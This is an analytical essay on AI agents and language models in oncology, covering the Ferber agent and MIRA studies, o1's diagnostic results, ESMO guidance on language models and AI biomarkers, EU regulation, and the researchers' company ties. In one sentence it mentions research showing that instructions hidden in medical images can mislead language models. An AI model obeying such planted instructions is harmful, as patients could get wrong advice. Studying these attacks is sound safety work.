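*How AI agents will change cancer research and oncology* (2024), a comment in *Nature Cancer*, argued that deep learning models still need a person to connect the steps of a complex task, and that agents could take over this work. Six months later, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) reported a working agent built on GPT-4.

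The agent receives a description of a patient and a question with several parts, then selects the tools it needs. It can run slide models for MSI and for KRAS and BRAF mutations, have a vision model write a report on a scan, outline a tumor with MedSAM, and use a calculator. It can also search Google, PubMed and OncoKB, a database that links cancer mutations to drugs. The agent can use the result of one step in the next. For one patient, it outlined a tumor on two scans, passed both areas to the calculator and found that the tumor had grown by a factor of 2.14.

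It then splits the question into as many as 12 smaller ones and searches about 6,800 medical documents for passages similar in meaning to each. This search can return seriously misleading results because "Drug A is not approved" closely resembles a question about which drugs are approved. A second model therefore re-ranks the passages before GPT-4 writes its answer and cites them.

The team tested the agent on 20 fictional patients, most with cancers of the digestive system, and paired them with real scans and slides. Four clinicians with oncology expertise judged the answers by majority vote and resolved ties against the agent.

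| What the clinicians counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessary tools that the agent used successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Expected points in the answers, with tools and documents | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Expected points in the answers, GPT-4 alone | 30.3% |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

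The best-known result is the increase from 30.3 percent for GPT-4 alone to 87.2 percent with tools. These figures measure completeness, the share of the treatments and tests experts expected that appeared in the answer, although the paper's abstract calls it decision-making accuracy. GPT-4 alone couldn't look at the scans or slides, so much of the gap comes from access to information. That is a good reason to give a model tools, but it is little evidence of how well the model reasons.

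The error rates look worse per patient, averaging slightly more than one incorrect or harmful statement (22 in total) and about three citations that failed to support the text. No oncologists answered the same cases, so there is no doctor's score for comparison. The test was also easy for the slide models, because the team had trained them on TCGA and took the patients' slides from the same source.

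Ferber and colleagues reasonably call their work a proof of concept. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, likewise finds that the work shows "technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness". According to *Precision oncology*, another 2026 review, theirs was still the only study with direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in oncology.

The agent also exposed a conflict between the two halves of Kather's position, because in 2025 the group could not show an agent that was both capable and private. The capable version used GPT-4, which runs on a company's servers, so the team considered it unsuitable for real patient data. They also tried two models that a hospital could run itself, but Llama-3 completed only 39 percent of the necessary tool uses and Mixtral 8 percent. Those two models are now more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what a hospital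 could run today.

### A newer agent in a simulated emergency department

The agent used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is also long out of date. The group's next system, MIRA, used OpenAI's later o1 series for planning. Ferber and colleagues placed it in a copy of an electronic health record, where it could question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and admit the patient to hospital. A second language model played the patient and answered only from the history in a real patient's notes.

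MIRA and four board-certified physicians worked through the same 311 cases, which came from a Boston hospital's records and covered eight illnesses. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8 percent of the cases and the physicians in 78.1 percent. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, was right in 71.1 percent. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

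This is much stronger evidence than the 20 fictional patients provided, but the setup may have favored MIRA in two ways. The system offered no standard panels of blood tests, so users had to pick each test from a list of 246. The board-certified physicians ordered only 28 percent of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 51 percent for MIRA, and some of that difference may be because picking tests one by one was tedious. The team also excluded patients whose admission diagnosis differed from their final one. That kept the cases solvable from first-day data, but it removed many of the patients for whom a second opinion would matter most.

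MIRA's results also provide little evidence about cancer. Only 21 of the 311 patients had cancer, all of it pancreatic, and in those cases MIRA merely matched the board-certified physicians.

### "Medical reasoning is superhuman now"

Kather put this sentence on one of his slides for the National Academies. As evidence he cited a 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, with "superhuman" gone from both the title and the abstract. The final version still reports that the model outperformed physicians.

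The most realistic of their experiments used 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which also supplied the records for MIRA's cases. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses from the written record, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had produced them. At triage, when doctors have the least information, o1 had the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 patients, while the physicians had it for 42 and 38. By admission, o1 had it for 62 and the physicians for 60 and 53. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world."

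The lead was larger on five written cases about patient management, where o1-preview scored 89 percent and physicians using ordinary reference works scored 34 percent. But those physicians had taken the cases in an earlier study, and allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap can't be clearly attributed to a better model.

The model was not significantly better than physicians at naming the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Kather's slide also quotes a remark that the model couldn't have memorized one set of six cases because they had never been public. This is a good point, but the model's lead over physicians on those cases fell just short of statistical significance.

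So "superhuman" is a defensible description of how well AI lists diagnoses from a written record, and probably more so today, since o1 is an old model. But it overstates AI's ability in medical reasoning as a whole. Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote in a commentary on the *Science* paper that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

Several experts made the objection more specific in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the model gave second opinions and did not manage patients. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London pointed out that it worked from text alone, without scans or a physical examination. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients it got wrong, since its errors might cluster among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

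A researcher who tested 21 models in 2026 told Medical Economics that listing possible diagnoses was by far their weakest area and had barely improved in three years. This is hard to reconcile with the Boston result, although differences in the cases and scoring may explain part of the discrepancy.

### From written cases to patient care

Even if the models are as good as Kather says, they help patients only if they improve care. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that a good list of diagnoses "is not the same as improving patient care". The main disagreement is whether models that do well on cases also improve care, and the earlier studies that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison give a reason to doubt it. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, while physicians who could use it scored 76 percent and those who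 couldn't scored 74 percent.

On the management cases, GPT-4 did improve physicians' scores, from 34 to 41 percent, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored alone. Xing suspects they were deferring to it. So doctors may ignore correct advice or follow incorrect advice, and testing the model alone can't detect either problem.

Kather's group acknowledges much of this. *Artificial intelligence agents in cancer research and oncology* (Truhn, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a review with Kather as last author, describes agents as able to handle complex problems that earlier AI could not, but also discusses the obstacles to using them. In his post about the review, *AI Agents in Cancer Research and Oncology*, Kather lists validation, regulation, fitting agents into daily work and automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it) as unsolved. The MIRA team also wants physicians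 to approve what an agent recommends and calls for tests in real hospitals.

A randomized trial could settle the question. Cancer teams at several hospitals would treat patients either as usual or with an agent's advice, assigned at random. Doctors in the agent group would write down their own plan before seeing the advice, so researchers could tell how often it changed the plan and whether the change was an improvement. The researchers would then measure whether patients received the right treatment, how soon they received it, how many suffered serious harm, and eventually how long and how well they lived. They would also need to enroll enough older patients, patients with rare tumors and patients who don't speak the local language to see where the agent fails.

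Survival results in cancer can take years, but the field changes quickly. Kather wrote that parts of his group's review were "already outdated" when it came out. If a trial used the same model throughout, that model would no longer be in use by the time the results arrived. Researchers would do better to set rules in advance for replacing the model during the trial, and to rely first on outcomes that appear within months, such as treatment errors and emergency admissions.

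## Guidance, regulation and company ties

Kather wants doctors to use medical AI, but only where developers have produced evidence that suits the intended use. He also wants regulators to write rules for general-purpose models, because existing medical device law is designed for software with one narrow task.

Kather's own statements are mostly general. Language models "offer great potential, but also harbor risks", he said in 2024, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of large language models in medicine*. He was more specific in *Guardrails for the use of generalist AI in cancer care* (2024), a two-page comment with Stephen Gilbert, the EKFZ's professor of medical device regulatory science. They wrote that policy makers could "radically adapt frameworks, block generalist approaches or force them onto narrower tracks", and they preferred flexible rules. TU Dresden (2024) reported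 their argument that nobody could stop patients and doctors from using general models, so doctors should keep the central role of interpreting the output.

Kather is last author on two sets of guidance that ESMO published in late 2025, one by a panel of 20 experts and the other by a panel of 37. He helped lead both efforts, but the detailed requirements in the guidance are the panels' joint recommendations and do not have the force of law.

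### ELCAP and language models

*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), or ELCAP, came out of a Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft statements over several rounds until enough of them agree. The panel sorted systems by who uses them, since a doctor may catch an error that a patient would act on. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of LLMs in oncology* gives the demands for each type:

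- Type 1 systems face patients. They include chatbots that explain a treatment or help with symptoms. They should add to professional care, under supervision, with strong data protection and a clear route to a human when the patient needs one.
- Type 2 systems face clinicians and help with decisions, paperwork or translation. They need formal validation and openly stated limits, and a human remains accountable for every clinical decision.
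- Type 3 systems run in the background of electronic health records, where they extract data, write summaries or match patients to clinical trials. The hospital should test them before use, monitor them for bias and changes in performance, and validate them again when its processes or data sources change.

Miriam Koopman of the University Medical Center Utrecht, a co-author, said in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that a gap in a patient's record can lead a model to invent a clinical detail, and that a patient who asks an incomplete question may get misleading advice. She said it was not yet clear how to guide patients toward safe use. She also wants clinicians to know about the background systems that already run in many hospitals.

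Most of these safeguards rely on human oversight, which the studies of physicians using GPT-4 suggest may be less effective than it sounds. Kather's group has also shown that instructions hidden in the input can mislead language models that read medical images.

ELCAP is also in some tension with Kather's own view of the models. In his talk at the National Academies, he presented it on the slide right after "Medical reasoning is superhuman now". If that claim is right, the case for keeping doctors in charge has to rest on something other than better reasoning, such as their legal responsibility and their ability to examine the patient.

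ELCAP covers only assistive models. It therefore excludes agents, which can act without a direct prompt, including the one Kather's group built. Kather expects oncology to adopt agents next and said they "will require dedicated future guidance".

### EBAI and AI biomarkers

In the second document, *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues address biomarkers that software derives from slides, scans or other patient data. They start from the view that regulatory approval is necessary but not sufficient, and cite a finding that more than 40 percent of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lacked clinical validation data in 2024. Their panel voted anonymously in four rounds and counted 75 percent agreement as consensus.

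| Class | What the software does | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures a known biomarker from the data a human expert would use | Scoring a protein stain in breast cancer | Agreement with at least two experts who can't see the AI's results or each other's |
| B | Predicts a known biomarker from different data | MSI from an ordinary tissue slide | Comparison with the standard laboratory test, using good stored data from routine care or trials |
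| C1 | Finds a new pattern that predicts the course of disease | Risk of recurrence from a slide | Comparison with established prognostic markers, using the same kinds of stored data |
| C2 | Finds a new pattern that predicts who benefits from a treatment | Response to immunotherapy from a chest scan | Comparison of at least two treatment groups, or with a validated marker; a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

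The panel's requirements increase with the risk. An error in class A is fairly easy to spot because a pathologist can look at the same stain. Nobody can check a class C2 prediction by eye, and a marker that merely identifies patients who do well on any treatment could be mistaken for one that identifies who benefits from a particular drug. The panel therefore wants a comparison between treatments. The ArteraAI Prostate Test met this standard with data from a randomized trial. Short-term hormone therapy significantly reduced the spread of prostate cancer only in patients whom the test had marked as likely to benefit.

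Some rules apply to every class. Developers must test on patients from entirely separate sources, report several measures of performance, and check calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk have the outcome. After adoption, hospitals should monitor the software automatically and investigate when its performance drops.

The panel recommended checks for unfair performance within a patient group but didn't require them. It reasoned that fairness is distinct from performance across populations, which developers must show, and that early studies may not address fairness. Leaving these checks optional is arguably the weakest part of EBAI, because an MSI filter's missed cases could be concentrated in one group of patients.

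### An MSI filter under EBAI

A model that predicts MSI from slides belongs in class B, whereas one that predicts it from DNA sequencing data would be in class A because the laboratory already uses those data.

The developers would first state what the model is for. For a filter that rules out MSI, the key figure is the negative predictive value. They would then compare the model with laboratory results in patients from new sources. Kather's 2019 results on DACHS patients would count as independent validation by this standard, unlike those on TCGA patients. The developers would also have to show that the model works across the scanners and laboratories where hospitals will use it. Evidence from surgical samples of bowel cancer wouldn't justify using the model on biopsies or on stomach cancer.

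The recommendation on negative results has the largest practical effect. Aldea and colleagues write that the standard test should always confirm these results unless developers have shown the AI to be at least as good. In the earlier example, a model flags 254 of 1,000 bowel tumors and clears 746, including 15 with MSI. If the laboratory has to test both groups, the filter saves no tests, though it could still save time if flagged patients are tested first. Before the laboratory could skip the cleared tumors, developers would have to show that the model is no worse than the laboratory test, within a margin set before the study.

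The rule is a poor fit for a hospital that tests very few patients, since such a hospital has the most to gain from a filter. Requiring it to also test the 746 tumors the filter cleared could make the program unaffordable. The panel recognizes wider access to testing as a benefit of class B tools, so its strict rule on negative results makes more sense where full testing is already available.

EAGLE, a lung cancer model that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR, is an example of how a hospital can use such a tool at little risk. It reduces the number of rapid EGFR tests, but every patient still gets full sequencing. Its developers also ran a "silent" trial, in which the software analyzed new patients' cases without affecting their care. Most of the panel wanted such trials for class B, but the majority was too small for consensus. EBAI therefore does not call for the prospective test that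 would best show whether an MSI filter is safe.

To replace the laboratory test altogether, the model would have to meet a higher standard, with an error rate no worse than the variation among standard molecular tests. For the next one to two years, the panel also wants evidence linking the AI result to patient outcomes. Even then, 28.6 percent of the experts would recommend a confirmatory test before treatment. Patients would also need to know that AI had helped determine their diagnosis or treatment.

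EBAI only partly addresses the dispute over confounded biomarkers. The panel suggests hiding the tumor tissue in an image to see whether accuracy falls. This could expose a network that relies on a hospital's stain, but it would do little to expose one that predicts a BRAF mutation by detecting MSI, because both signals are in the tumor.

### Language models and agents as medical devices

EBAI treats AI biomarkers as single-purpose tools, which existing device law can handle reasonably well. Language models are harder to regulate. Oscar Freyer of the EKFZ, with Isabella Wiest, Kather and Gilbert, reviewed health products built on them in *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024). They concluded that an app that gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under both EU and US law and needs approval. Companies had already put unapproved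 products of this kind on the market.

Approval is difficult because the same model can answer an almost unlimited range of questions, its answers vary, and it sometimes makes things up. Freyer and his co-authors wanted new rules for such products and wanted authorities to enforce the existing ones in the meantime. They warned that if regulators were too afraid of large technology companies to act, harm to patients would eventually force them to act and would also damage the prospects of useful products.

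In 2025, Freyer, Sanddhya Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert turned to agents in a *Nature Medicine* article. Device law, they argued, assumes a product that does one thing, stays the same after approval and works under human supervision. An agent may do none of these. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare* describes their proposals, which run from quick fixes to a new system:

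1. Regulators could soon choose not to enforce some requirements for certain agents, or classify some systems with a medical purpose as something other than medical devices.
2. In the medium term, developers could volunteer for a different route to approval, in which regulators follow a product's performance in real use and allow repeated updates. A company that broke the rules would have to return to the ordinary route.
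3. In the long term, regulators could treat agents more like doctors in training, who earn independence in stages by showing that they work safely.

They considered the voluntary and adaptive routes the most realistic. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the testing of new products under looser rules, take too much of the authorities' time to work on a large scale. They expected meaningful use of autonomous agents in healthcare to remain impossible in the medium term without substantial reform.

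The second proposal is the strongest because it produces the evidence from real care that agents still lack. The first is harder to reconcile with the 2024 call for enforcement. Regulators could distinguish a consumer app that makes medical claims from a supervised agent in a hospital, but an agent that prescribes drugs, as MIRA did in simulation, seems a poor candidate for an exemption. The comparison with doctors is attractive but limited, because a company can replace a model overnight and run the same flawed version in hundreds of hospitals. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the examination with each major update.

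Testing an agent's parts separately doesn't solve the problem either. An MSI model might pass EBAI on its own, but *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that it remains unresolved who is responsible for the combined workflow when an agent uses such tools.

### European law and its critics

As of late 2026, medical AI in the EU must comply mainly with device law. The Medical Devices Regulation covers most medical software, and a related regulation covers diagnostic tests on samples such as tissue. Aldea and colleagues expect an EBAI class B biomarker to fall into class C or D of the second regulation, its two highest risk classes. The letters in the two systems are unrelated.

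The risk class of software that informs treatment or diagnosis depends on how much harm an error could do. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a weakness in this system. The maker's intended purpose determines whether a product is a device at all, but in practice doctors may follow the advice of software that was intended only to inform their decisions.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI, which includes software for diagnosis and clinical decisions, according to Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to medical devices, which gives their makers an extra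 year. But the delay does little to remove the barriers that Freyer's team described, because those come from device law.

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed exempting AI medical devices from most of the AI Act and overseeing them under device law, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains. Supporters think AI requirements belong in device law and that a second law mostly duplicates work. Gilbert told Medical Device Network that many stakeholders had argued for putting the requirements in device law, although he hadn't entirely expected the Commission to do it.

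Other critics think the rules as a whole keep useful tools from patients. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports the complaint that the AI Act has begun "shielding them from its benefits". The article names OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians among the affected products. It also says many healthcare providers are delaying the use of software that writes notes during patient visits, even though it might count as low-risk.

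The complaint is persuasive for note-taking software, where a doctor can correct the draft and the time saved is easy to measure. It is less persuasive for software that recommends cancer treatment, because a delay harms patients only if the software would have improved their care.

The device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), responded to the Digital Omnibus by asking for clearer and better-aligned law rather than the abolition of the rules. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the association welcomed the postponement as a practical necessity and supported the European Parliament's decision to keep the substance of the high-risk requirements for medical devices.

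### Company ties

Kather has financial ties to companies in the field that the ESMO guidance covers. In the disclosures for his 2026 talk, he listed advisory and consulting work for the French company Bioptimus and shares in the German companies StratifAI, Synagen and Spira Labs. He also listed honoraria from AstraZeneca, Bayer, Daiichi Sankyo, Eisai, Janssen, MSD, BMS, Roche, Pfizer and Fresenius.

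Bioptimus builds foundation models for biology, including models that analyze tissue slides. Developers can build biomarkers in EBAI's classes B and C on such models. StratifAI develops AI biomarkers from tissue slides, so EBAI applies directly to its field. The disclosures don't describe Synagen's or Spira Labs' products, so their overlap with the guidance is unclear. Dyke Ferber, first author of the oncology agent paper and a member of the EBAI panel, works for Synagen and owns part of it.

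The EBAI paper has a longer list for Kather, including part-time work at StratifAI and fees for advising Owkin. The StratifAI work appears with his shareholdings under "no personal remuneration". Owkin's MSI tool, MSIntuit, is the kind of product that falls in EBAI's class B. Among the drug companies, MSD and BMS sell checkpoint inhibitors, which doctors give to patients with MSI tumors.

ESMO reviewed the panelists' disclosures under its conflict-of-interest policy. A shareholder could benefit from either lenient requirements, which would help a company reach the market sooner, or strict ones, which would favor a company that already has good data.
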